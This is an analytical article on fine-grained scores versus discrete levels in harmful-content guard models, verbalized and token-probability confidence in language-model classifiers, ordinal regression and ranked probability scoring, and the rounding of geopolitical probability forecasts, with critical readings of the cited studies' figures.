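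FlexGuard is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It first learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning, which reinforces the answers that earn a higher reward. The reward has two parts. The first is 1 point for the right category of harm and −1 for a wrong one. The second falls linearly with the score's error, from 2 points for matching the target to −2 for the largest possible error. If the target is 70, a score of 70 earns 2 points, a score of 60 earns 1.43 and a score of 0 earns −2.

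A platform can take its threshold from the tier edges in the rubric, using 20 if it is strict, 40 if it is moderate and 60 if it is loose. Or it can try every threshold from 0 to 100 on a labelled validation set and keep the one with the highest F1. FlexBench reserves 400 examples for this search.

### FlexGuard against its rivals

The researchers adapted each competing model to the three regimes. They tuned a threshold on Qwen3Guard's label probabilities. For BingoGuard, which outputs severity levels, they chose the best level as the cutoff for each regime. They gave Doubao-1.8, a general-purpose model from ByteDance, a written rubric for each regime and asked for a yes-or-no decision. The table shows F1 on prompts, and its last column shows the average F1 on responses.

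| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, thresholds at tier edges | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| BingoGuard, tuned levels | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

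The researchers consider the fall in Qwen3Guard's F1 from 83.0 to 67.1 a sign that the model is brittle, but most of the fall could come from changes in how common harmful cases are, which affects F1. Harmful cases make up 50% of FlexBench under the strict regime, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. A classifier that detected 80% of harmful cases and flagged 20% of harmless ones under every regime would have F1 scores of 80, 75 and 67, which is close to Qwen3Guard's pattern on prompts.

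Comparing two models under the same regime avoids this problem. On prompts, FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 1 point under the strict regime, 8 under the moderate one and 11 under the loose one. This makes sense if Qwen3Guard's probability mainly measures whether content is unsafe at all. Such a score can separate Benign content from the rest, but the loose regime requires separating Moderate from High, and both may receive the same probability of being unsafe. A severity score is better suited to that task, regardless of how many values it has.

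Some of the rivals' results are suspiciously low. WildGuard's tuned scores on responses are 66.67 under the strict regime and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what a filter would get by flagging everything. With its ordinary settings, WildGuard scores 77.54 under the moderate regime, so tuning lowered its score by 23 points. Tuning also lowered BingoGuard's average on prompts, from 75.7 to 74.2. On responses, Qwen3Guard in loose mode averages 77.8 without tuning, within a point of FlexGuard with thresholds at the tier edges. The researchers also state that FlexGuard beats GPT-5 by 9.64% on responses, but the averages in their results table are 80.29 and 77.43, a lead of 3.7%.

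FlexBench also favors FlexGuard, because its annotators used the same rubrics as FlexGuard's judge. On public benchmarks with safe-or-unsafe labels, FlexGuard's lead mostly disappears. It averages 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly less than BingoGuard's 84.4. On responses, it averages 88.3, compared with 87.6 for Qwen3Guard.

### Does the score hold more than five levels?

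A score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, but FlexGuard's targets start from five tiers, and FlexBench's human labels also use five. A model that always named the right tier, without giving a score, would get a perfect result on FlexBench under all three regimes. FlexBench therefore can't directly show whether a text scored 75 is worse than one scored 65.

The two FlexGuard rows in the table indirectly measure the value of the finer score. With thresholds at 20, 40 and 60, only the tier matters, so scores of 65 and 75 lead to the same decision, and that row is in effect the result for a coarse FlexGuard. Tuned thresholds can fall inside a tier and so use the rest of the number. They raise the average by 1.5 points on prompts and 1.6 on responses. These gains may overstate the value of the finer score, because the largest one, from 77.0 to 82.4 on responses under the loose regime, could have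 come from moving the threshold down a whole tier, which a five-level model could also do. Under the moderate regime, tuning lowered F1 by about half a point.

On prompts, the coarse version of FlexGuard beats BingoGuard's better average by 4.6 points. On responses, it beats PKU-SafeRLHF, the best rival that uses discrete levels, by 1.8 points. Most of FlexGuard's lead over discrete levels on prompts, and about half of it on responses, therefore doesn't depend on the finer score.

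The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the training, support the same conclusion. A model trained only on safe and unsafe labels averages 64.3 on prompts. In one variant, the researchers replaced each label with a random number, usually low for safe examples and high for unsafe ones. The model learned to use many score values, but the targets contained no more information about severity than the labels had. The average on prompts went from 64.3 to 64.6, and the average on responses fell from 64.6 to 58.5. Additional score values do not help if the training data gives the model no reason to prefer one over another.

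Using rubric scores with rescaling raised the average on prompts to 77.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8. (For rubric scores without rescaling, the paper gives an average of 67.0 and a worst regime of 73.1, which can't both be right because the worst regime can't score above the average.) Removing the score from the reward, so that only the category of harm counted, reduced the average to 69.7. Because this removed all information about severity from the reward, the drop shows that severity matters, but not that 101 values are better than five. Testing that would require training FlexGuard again with every target rounded to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, which the paper doesn't do.

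The last digit of a FlexGuard score may not be reliable. In the paper's sample output, for a response describing methods of torture, FlexGuard starts from a base of 80 and adds 8, 3 and 3 to reach 94. The rubric's base for that tier is 90, which would have given 104. The judge's scores follow human tiers quite closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on prompts and 0.81 on responses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But those correlations also use tiers as the standard, so they don't test the order within a tier. Researchers could test it by showing people two texts that are both rated High and asking which is worse.

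A fine score can also be useful if it breaks ties by how likely a text is to belong in the next tier up, rather than by severity. FlexGuard's reward discourages the model from expressing this likelihood. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a correct score of 30 and a 40% probability to 70. Because the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is 30, with an expected error of 16 points, compared with 19.2 for the probability-weighted average, 46. A platform with a loose threshold of 60 would see only the 30 and couldn't tell that there was a 40% chance of a violation.

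### Levels and a fine score from one model

Ordinal regression, a statistical method for outcomes that have an order but no natural units, gives both the levels and the missing probabilities. It assumes that each text has a position on a continuous line and that cut points divide the line into tiers. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which recommends the method for analysing questionnaires, notes that K tiers need K − 1 cut points. The model is:

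P(Y ≤ k | x) = σ(θ_k − f(x))

Here x is the text, Y is its tier, f(x) is a fine score that rises with severity, and θ_k is the cut point between tier k and the next tier up. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If f(x) is far below θ_k, the text is almost certainly in tier k or lower. If f(x) equals θ_k, the probability that the text is in tier k or lower is one half.

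Suppose the four cut points between FlexBench's tiers are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a message has a score of 3. The chance that it is Benign is σ(0 − 3), or 5%. The chance that it is Low or below is σ(2 − 3), or 27%, and the chance that it is Moderate or below is σ(4 − 3), or 73%. Subtracting each from the next gives the chance of each tier, and Moderate is the most likely at 46%. The same score also gives a 95% chance of a violation for platforms under the strict regime, 73% under the moderate one and 27% under the loose one.

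A second message has a score of 3.8. Moderate is still its most likely tier, so a model that returned only the tier would give both messages the same label. But the second message has a 45% chance of being High or Extreme. If a loose platform considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm, it should review messages with at least a one-third chance of being High or Extreme, which includes the second message but not the first.

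Several statisticians developed this model in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Order Matters*, a paper on ordinal outcomes, but most credit goes to McCullagh (1980), whose *Regression Models for Ordinal Data* called it the proportional odds model. The name describes the model's main assumption, which is that when f(x) rises by 1, the odds of being above each cut point are multiplied by the same factor, about 2.7.

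In the original version, f(x) is a weighted sum of a few measured features. It can also be a neural network, as in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification* (2019), so a guard model could supply it. *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game design* (2026) trains the network and the cut points together by maximizing the probability of the correct levels, so the cut points can be unevenly spaced. FlexGuard's rubric, by contrast, makes every tier 20 points wide, although the step from Benign to Low may not be as large as the step from High to Extreme.

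Separating the score from the cut points helps when a policy becomes stricter or looser. If a platform decides to ban half of what it used to regard as Moderate, it can keep f(x) and estimate one new cut point from examples labelled under the new rule. Qwen3Guard's three labels can't divide the Moderate tier this way, but FlexGuard's score can if it ranks texts within that tier by severity. Ordinal regression has the same limitation, because training on tiers teaches the model which texts are close to a boundary but gives it no direct information about which of two clearly Moderate texts is worse.

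### Scoring a forecast over ordered levels

If a model gives a probability for each tier, its forecasts need to be scored with a penalty that takes the order of the tiers into account, which the ordinary multiclass Brier score does not do. Galdran's *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) gives an example with three classes, which could be Benign, Low and High. The correct class is Benign. One forecast gives Benign 1/4 and Low 3/4, and another gives Benign 1/4 and High 3/4. The second is further from the truth, but both receive the same Brier score and the same logarithmic score, another common penalty.

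The ranked probability score fixes this by asking a yes-or-no question at every cut: is the text at or below this tier? It takes the Brier score for each answer and averages them:

RPS = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ (P(Y ≤ k | x) − o_k)², summed over k = 1 to K − 1

The outcome o_k is 1 if the true tier is k or lower, and 0 otherwise. In Galdran's example, both forecasts give 1/4 at the first cut, where the outcome is 1, so each gets a penalty of 0.5625. At the second cut, the first forecast gives 1 and gets no penalty, while the second still gives 1/4 and gets another 0.5625. Averaged over the two cuts, their scores are 0.28 and 0.56, so the forecast that confused Benign with High has twice the penalty.

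Meteorologists introduced the ranked probability score in 1969 to evaluate forecasts over ordered categories. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as a proper scoring rule. This follows from the formula, because each term is a Brier score. With two tiers there is only one cut, so the formula reduces to a single Brier score.

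For FlexBench, the first three cuts are the strict, moderate and loose regimes, and the fourth bans only Extreme content. The ranked probability score would average how good the model's probabilities are across all four. It would be a useful addition to F1, which is calculated at one threshold per regime and changes with the share of harmful cases. It could also show whether a model's probabilities are less confident on cases it is more likely to get wrong, which a single FlexGuard score can't.

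*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two drawbacks of the score. First, the penalty for a confident mistake grows only in proportion to the distance between the labels, so the penalty for calling an Extreme text Benign is four times as large as for calling it High. Some users may want a steeper penalty. Second, the score tends to favour forecasts that are spread symmetrically. A platform can partly reduce the first problem by giving more weight to the cuts it cares about. The weighted sum is still proper because it is a sum of Brier scores.

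### Policy changes that no threshold can follow

All these methods place every text on a single scale from harmless to harmful. A platform can move its threshold along that scale, but policies also differ on which content is worse. *FlexGuard* gives the example that X permits consensual adult content if users label it, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content. If a community bans all nudity but allows graphic descriptions of violence, and a news site does the opposite, one severity score cannot satisfy both, even with a different threshold for each.

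Relaxing the proportional odds assumption doesn't solve this. Each cut could then have its own scoring function, so that insults matter for the cut between Benign and Low, and practical instructions matter for the cut between High and Extreme. But the model may then give a text a 40% chance of being Benign and only a 30% chance of being Low or below, which is impossible because "Low or below" includes Benign. *On Generalizing Cumulative Ordered Regression Models* argues that these contradictions arise because the tiers no longer divide a single line.

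Separate scores for each kind of harm are a better solution. A platform using *YuFeng-XGuard* can set a different threshold for each of the model's categories, such as drug crimes, cyberbullying and personal privacy. The scores are the model's confidence in the category it has chosen, so they don't measure severity within a category.

YuFeng-XGuard also accepts policy changes written in plain language in its instructions. On a test in which new rules banned certain items from an online shop, it reached an F1 of 0.91. When the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, F1 was only 0.75, because the model caught 89% of violations but only 65% of the texts it flagged violated the revised rule. A platform that makes such a change needs new labelled examples to find out how many of the model's flags are wrong, whether the model outputs three labels or a 0–100 score.

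## Language models asked to state their confidence

A team without a guard model can use a general-purpose language model instead. The prompt might ask for a yes or no on whether a message is a threat, followed by a confidence from 0 to 1. The model writes the number as ordinary text, so this works even when the provider returns only text. Researchers usually call this stated number verbalized confidence. In practice, the model uses very few of the hundred or more values it could write.

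Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted how few distinct values models use when they state their confidence. They ran nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ asks about the content of a passage, MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, and PubMedQA asks about biomedical research. They excluded two models from BoolQ for giving too many malformed answers, which left 25 pairs of model and dataset. For each pair, they compared the stated confidence with six other scores that combined up to ten queries about the same case. For the two models that reveal token probabilities, they also tested scores built from those.

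### From confidence in an answer to a probability

A stated confidence *c* refers to the answer the model chose. If the model answers "no, 0.95" when asked about a threat, the probability of a threat is 0.05. Sun and colleagues therefore convert *c* into a class probability *s*:

s = c if the answer is yes, and s = 1 − c if the answer is no

Without this step, a message given a confident "no" would score higher than one given a hesitant "yes, 0.55". Sun and colleagues argue that stated confidence has a poor reputation partly because studies evaluated *c* when the task required *s*.

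In this setting, the system accepts the model's yes-or-no answer if the model is confident enough and sends other cases to a person. The threshold applies to *q*, the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both give a *q* of 0.9, so the system must accept both cases or neither. The acceptance levels are the distinct values of *q* in the test set, rounded to four decimals, and an operator can't have more useful thresholds than there are levels. On MNLI, GPT-4o-mini used four different probabilities, which gave only two acceptance levels. A safety filter that acts only on likely harm would threshold *s* instead, so it could have up to twice as many levels.

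A count of levels can mislead if nearly all cases share one of them. Sun and colleagues therefore also divide the range from 0.5 to 1 into 20 equal bins and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of test cases in bin b, and the logarithm is natural. The entropy is 0 if every case falls in one bin and 3.0 if the cases are spread evenly over all 20. Raising *e* to the power H gives the number of equally full bins that would have the same entropy.

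### Good ranking, six levels

Stated confidence ranked cases well. The researchers measured ranking by PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. A random ranking scores about 0.64 when 64% of cases are positive, so they rescaled PR-AUC to run from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. The 25 pairs averaged 0.80 on the rescaled measure and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95.

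The median number of acceptance levels was six, and the maximum was 13. In the median pair, 58% of the test cases shared the most common level. The median entropy was 1.1, equivalent to three equally full bins. GPT-5-nano had only one level on each of the three datasets, so no threshold could separate its answers.

Newer models also use few of the available values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to state their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions but answered only 79% of those correctly.

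When so many cases tie, small choices in an evaluation can decide its result. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's stated confidence is usable. The test sorts answers into high and low confidence, and an early version split each model's answers at the median. In one tally, 31 of 33 models passed when answers exactly at the median counted as high, but 28 of the 33 failed when those answers counted as low.

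### Asking for more digits

Sun and colleagues tried to get finer confidence scores by asking models for three decimals, but the ranking got worse in all six model-dataset pairs they tested. PR-AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.822 for Llama-3.1-70B on MNLI, and from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA. They conclude that the extra digits are noise.

The request for decimals must also have changed the model's answers or the leading digits of its confidence, because noise in the last digits can't explain drops this large. If a model that used to write 0.95 now wrote 0.951 or 0.948 at random, it would break ties at random, and the ranking would be about as good as before. The PR-AUC of 0.580 on PubMedQA is lower than a random ranking would get. The result is still a good reason not to ask for decimals, but it doesn't show what information, if any, the third decimal contains.

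Wider scales don't reliably reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied judge models, which are language models that rate other models' responses. When GPT-4o rated pairs of responses, it gave both the same rating in 17% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and in 20% on a scale from 1 to 99. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%.

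Dai and Wang found that a 0–20 scale worked better than a 0–100 scale for all seven models they compared. They measured the gap between confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong ones, in standard deviations. The average gap was 1.59 on the 0–20 scale, 1.51 on the 0–100 scale and 1.34 on a 0–5 scale. To calculate this, they first split the answers at a fixed point, such as 0.9 of the maximum score. Only a score of 5 is above that point on the 0–5 scale, while 19 and 20 are both above it on the 0–20 scale, so part of the difference may come from where the split falls.

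Their other experiments suggest that models tend to give certain numbers whatever the scale means. With a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the answers were still multiples of five. With a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the answers clustered even closer to the top.

### Token probabilities

A better source of fine scores is the calculation the model makes before it writes anything. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If the next token is the verdict, an operator can add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean yes and divide by the total for yes and no:

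P(yes) = (probability of yes tokens) / (probability of yes tokens + probability of no tokens)

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of this number, because the verdict records only which side of a threshold the number fell on. In *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, Praharaj and Kasundra (2025) derive scores from token probabilities for content-safety models such as Llama Guard, so that platforms can set thresholds for each category. Ovalle and colleagues used the same method to get a finer score from Qwen3Guard.

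Sun and colleagues could test it on two models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. PR-AUC was 0.003 to 0.050 higher than with stated confidence, and the number of acceptance levels rose to between 24 and 91. But 65% to 94% of cases had a *q* above 0.99.

This saturation follows from how the model turns raw scores into probabilities. With two possible verdicts, P(yes) is σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between their raw scores and σ is the same function that ordinal regression uses. A gap of 5 gives 0.993, a gap of 10 gives 0.99995 and a gap of 15 gives 0.9999997. The step from 10 to 15 is as large as the step from 5 to 10, but the probabilities for 10 and 15 both round to 1.0000 at four decimals.

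Temperature scaling divides every gap by a constant T, which engineers fit on labelled cases. With T = 4, gaps of 10 and 15 become 2.5 and 3.75, and the probabilities become 0.924 and 0.977. A larger gap still gives a larger probability, so the cases keep their order and any ties remain.

Scaling helps only an operator who rounds scores or chooses from a fixed list of thresholds. Sun and colleagues used a list of 200 thresholds, about 100 of them in the range of *q*. With that list and a 5% limit on errors, scaling raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could decide automatically from 0–5% to 63–75%. An operator who stored the unrounded scores and could put a threshold anywhere would have had the higher figure without scaling.

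The main obstacle is access to token probabilities, which seven of the nine models in the study don't reveal. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared models for finding risky accounts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, but had to leave out Claude, Doubao and GLM because their interfaces return no token probabilities. Even when a provider reveals them, they may be coarse. In *SIRF*, GPT-5.4 produced only 17.5% as many distinct values as there were cases, compared with 66% to 76% for the other models.

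### Averaging over the numbers a model might write

The same idea works when the model writes a number instead of a verdict. A model that writes 95 may have given a substantial probability to 85 or 90 as well. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, average each digit over the model's probabilities for it. Suppose the model gives the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The average is 87 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the score is 91. (This treats the digits as independent, which is only approximately true.)

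Qwen3-32B was tested on four datasets. On SST-2, where the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it stated only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Averaging raised the number of different values to 630 on SST-2 and to as many as 2,227 on the other datasets. To get 98% accuracy on the SST-2 cases the model decides, an operator would have to reject 39.7% of cases using the stated values, but only 28.1% using the averaged ones.

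That gain looks less impressive beside the alternatives. The next looser threshold on the stated numbers rejects 23.6% of cases and reaches 97.9% accuracy on the rest. These percentages imply 14 errors in about 665 accepted cases, one too many to meet the 98% target. An operator could also randomly reject about a sixth of the cases that tie between the two thresholds. That would reach 98% on average while rejecting about 26% of all cases, slightly fewer than the averaged score needs. The two-point difference means little with so few errors, but the averaged score has no clear advantage over random rejection among tied cases on this dataset.

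Across all four datasets, averaging did improve the ranking a little. Merdjanovska and colleagues plot accuracy against the share of cases rejected, and the area under this curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. They also show that this measure can easily overrate coarse scores. One method asks the model the same question four times and uses the share of matching answers as the confidence. It ranked first of five methods when they joined the points on the curve with straight lines, and last when they used steps. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy, where every case is rejected, so a straight line up to that end adds area for accuracy that no threshold could achieve.

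Judge models provide stronger evidence that token probabilities contain information missing from the written number. Wang and colleagues compared the most likely rating with the probability-weighted average of all ratings. The average agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o's most likely ratings for two responses tied on the scale from 1 to 9, the averages picked the better response 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random tie-breaking.

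The gains were smaller on questions about safety. When the judges rated responses without reasoning first, the average raised accuracy from 88.5% to 89.7% for GPT-4o and from 78.2% to 80.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before rating, the average lowered its accuracy from 76.2% to 73.0%.

*TrustJudge* (2025) also recommends the average, because two responses can have the same most likely rating even when the judge's probabilities for them are quite different. If the provider returns only text, an operator can approximate the average by asking repeatedly with some randomness turned on. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, so a single written rating depends partly on chance.

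### Ten queries and a regression

Sun and colleagues obtained far more levels by asking ten questions about each case. One version uses sub-questions, such as whether two sentences share many words or whether a negation changes the meaning. Another uses ten paraphrases of the original question. A logistic regression fitted on labelled cases then weights the ten answers and combines them into a probability.

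The sub-question scores need weights because a high score on some sub-questions is evidence for the positive class, while a high score on others is evidence against it. On MNLI the positive class is "does not follow", so a high score for shared words is evidence against it. A plain average of the ten sub-question scores had a PR-AUC of 0.46 on MNLI, which is worse than random, while the regression reached 0.91.

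After temperature scaling, the sub-question score had a median of 228 acceptance levels, and only 3% of cases tied at the most common level. The median entropy was 2.4, equivalent to 11 equally full bins. Each test set contains only 267 or 300 cases, so most cases shared their level with few or no others. A larger test set would probably have produced more levels.

The extra levels rarely came with a better ranking. The sub-question score had a higher PR-AUC than stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs, and the paraphrase score did in 9. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI, where paraphrases raised PR-AUC from 0.80 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues conclude that combining queries helps weak models, meaning those with accuracy below about 85%. Their full results support a narrower claim, because all but one of the paraphrase gains of 0.04 or more were on MNLI. The exception was GPT-4o-mini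 on BoolQ, where the model was already 90% accurate.

Combining queries can also worsen the performance of strong models, mainly because of the sub-questions. For GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA, sub-questions lowered PR-AUC from 0.95 to 0.67, while paraphrases left it at 0.96. Across the eight pairs in which the model was more than 90% accurate, sub-questions lowered PR-AUC by an average of 0.08, while paraphrases barely changed it.

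Finer score levels let an operator get closer to an error limit, but a worse ranking can outweigh this gain. At a 5% error limit, the system could decide more cases automatically with the sub-question score than with stated confidence in only 11 of the 25 pairs. Adding random noise to the stated confidences, which creates new levels but no new information, left the share of automatic decisions unchanged in 17 of 18 pairs.

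The method needs ten times as many queries, and the sub-question version also needs at least 155 labelled examples. With sub-questions, unlike paraphrases, a reviewer can see which question led to a decision. A team that already has token probabilities gets much of the benefit with a tenth of the queries.

### Training a model to state its confidence

All these methods take the model as it is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead train it to write better numbers. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The training looks at the probability w_i that the model assigns to writing each number i, and applies this loss:

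loss = Σ w_i (y − i/N)², summed over i = 0 to N

Here N is the top of the scale, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Each term is the Brier score the model would get for writing that number, so the sum is its expected Brier score. The method requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so no one has to supply a correct confidence for the model to imitate.

Suppose the answer is right, and the model is equally likely to write 60 or 80. The expected loss is the average of 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10. If the model always wrote 70, the loss would be 0.09. In general, the expected loss equals the Brier score of the average number plus the variance of the numbers, so the training penalizes any spread. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest the true chance that the answer is right. If that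 chance is 0.667, the ideal model always writes 67.

A perfectly trained ConfTuner model would give all the probability to one number, so it could express at most 101 levels of confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, or 10 on a scale from 0 to 9. Averaging over its token probabilities would not add any levels. Real training falls short of this ideal, so the model probably still spreads some probability over other numbers. A loss that scored only the average, (y − average)², would allow this spread to remain, and the average could then fall between the levels.

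Li and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions. They sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, a measure called expected calibration error. For Llama-3.1-8B, this error fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Training used 2,000 questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

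They also tested coarser scales. On one question set, a Llama model had an AUC of 0.725 when trained on a scale from 0 to 9, and 0.738 when trained on a scale from 0 to 100. When they asked models trained on numbers to answer "high", "medium" or "low", the average AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.06, though some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format. These differences are small, but in the invented four-level filter, the detection rate under a strict limit on false alarms halved even though AUC barely changed.

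### Harmful content at a 1% false alarm rate

The granularity study provides little evidence about such strict limits. Its datasets test reading and inference, and 62% to 66% of their cases are positive, whereas harmful messages are usually rare. Each test set has only 100 to 115 negative cases, so a 1% false alarm limit would allow only one false alarm.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared stated confidence with a score calculated from token probabilities, using safety data. They asked the model QwQ-32B to classify texts from nine datasets of prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and state a confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated the token-probability score from the same outputs. The table shows detection rates with false alarms limited to 1%, with and without reasoning before the verdict. It includes five of the nine datasets and the average over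 all nine, weighted by size.

| Dataset | Token score, no reasoning | Token score, reasoning | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest prompts | 54.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| ToxicChat | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 23.2 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 29.0 |
| BeaverTails | 20.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XSTest responses | 94.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
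| Average of all nine | 30.6 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

When the model answered without reasoning, the token score caught three times as many harmful texts as stated confidence did. Stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine datasets. Yet the two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the failure to the model stating only a few distinct values. If more than 1% of safe texts share the highest value, any threshold low enough to flag a text will exceed the 1% limit on false positives.

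Flagging a random share of the tied texts would recover part of this loss, as with the invented four-level filter. The zeros therefore understate how much information stated confidence contains, although they are accurate for a platform that must treat tied texts alike.

Reasoning halved the average detection rate of the token score, even though it generally improved accuracy. For a Llama-3-8B model trained on safety data, the detection rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. The researchers stopped the models at different points in their reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe" each time. For one safe text, this probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over the false alarms also rose steadily, and by the end the models' confidence was almost as high for their mistakes as for their correct verdicts.

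This helps explain the weak results at low false alarm rates that Ovalle and colleagues found for models that reason before they answer. Ties may not be the only cause, because reasoning also pushes safe texts above harmful ones at the top of the ranking. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in judge models. When GPT-4o explained itself before rating a response, the spread of its probabilities over the ratings shrank by more than half.

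An instruction can reverse some of the loss in detection. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its detection rate on ToxicChat with reasoning on rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Models still did better overall without reasoning. Averaging the scores from both modes matched or beat the better mode, but the researchers tested this on detecting made-up answers, not harmful content.

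Xiaohongshu's live system already uses a token score without reasoning. Wu and colleagues' model writes only a verdict, and operators move the threshold on the probability of the verdict's first token when policies change. At 95% precision, the model finds 71% of risky accounts, but nearly 60% of the accounts in the test set were risky. It wrongly flags about 5.5% of non-risky accounts at this threshold, so if only one account in a hundred were risky, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

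## Geopolitical forecasts rounded into bins

A direct way to measure how much accuracy is lost by using levels is to round fine-grained probabilities with known outcomes and compare their scores before and after. The largest study of this kind used forecasts about world politics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, begin with an example from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. Intelligence analysts still mostly express probability in words, and many argue that world politics is too complex for anything finer. If they are right, rounding forecasts should not make them less accurate.

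### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

The forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The study covers 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions by 1,832 people who each made at least 25 predictions in a year. The project randomly assigned some of them to an hour of training and some to teams. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

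Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. They took the number of bins from the language of intelligence reports. "We assess" implies only that a statement is probably true, which gives two bins, with midpoints of 0.25 and 0.75. Low, moderate and high confidence give three bins, and a standard list of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" gives seven. For each question, they calculated the percentage change in a group's average Brier score. The table shows the mean change over all questions, with the median in brackets. The last column uses the seven unequal bins that US intelligence adopted in 2015, which are narrow at the ends (up to 5% and from 95%).

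| Group | Original Brier score | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven unequal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 (0.100) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
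| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding forecasts into two or three bins clearly made them worse. With seven equal bins, the loss was small for most people. The mean loss of 1.9% across all forecasters is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss of 1.2% is. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft based on a smaller set of forecasts, reports that rounding into two or three bins worsened the score on 86% of questions, and rounding into seven equal bins did so on 68%.

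### Why the best forecasters lost most

Superforecasters often gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 and were usually right. If one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins changes it to 1/14, or about 7%, and raises the score to 0.005. With two bins, the forecast becomes 25% and the score is 0.0625, more than 150 times the original. If the original forecast had been 30%, rounding it to 25% would have improved the score from 0.09 to 0.0625.

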